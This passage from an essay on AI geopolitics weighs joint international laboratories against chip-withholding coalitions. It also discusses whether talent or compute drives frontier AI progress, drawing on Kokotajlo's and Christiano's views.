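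Supporters of joint laboratories often mention CERN and Airbus. CERN shows that thousands of scientists from different countries can work together, but it publishes its results, so its members do not have to keep secrets from a rival. Airbus is a better comparison because it had to compete with an established American industry, but it could buy American engines and parts and had decades to catch up. Leicht gives his laboratory two years from launch to deploy a frontier model, and concludes that governments will almost certainly not pay for it.

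### Sharing research and withholding chips

A coalition of rivals that shares research is likely to be fragile, as Kokotajlo said, but the need to meet in person is probably a minor reason. Members can move their best people to one place, as the United States did at Los Alamos, and this is easier when only a few people have to move. It is harder to stop those people from leaving, to keep the results from the leader and to find enough chips. Two or three governments that paid for one laboratory would have a better chance than a large group of companies that promised to share everything.

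A coalition that withholds technology can work even if its members' researchers never speak to each other. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for a lithography machine without knowing anything about Japanese or American AI research. Such a coalition can still break up over lost sales or under pressure from a powerful ally, but these problems are common to embargoes.

Kokotajlo's premise has more to do with whether withholding chips would be worthwhile. If a few brilliant people produced most AI progress, a country with those people could do well with fewer chips, and an embargo would achieve less. A coalition would then have to keep those people from working for its target, which Britain could not do even with artisans. If Christiano is right that compute matters more, a chip embargo can do real damage.

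The evidence on frontier models favours Christiano, at least up to early 2025. This helps a leader's coalition that withholds chips from followers, as the United States and its allies do with China. It is less encouraging for followers who want to pool their research to compete with the United States, because they would need millions of American-designed chips to make the most of their pooled research.
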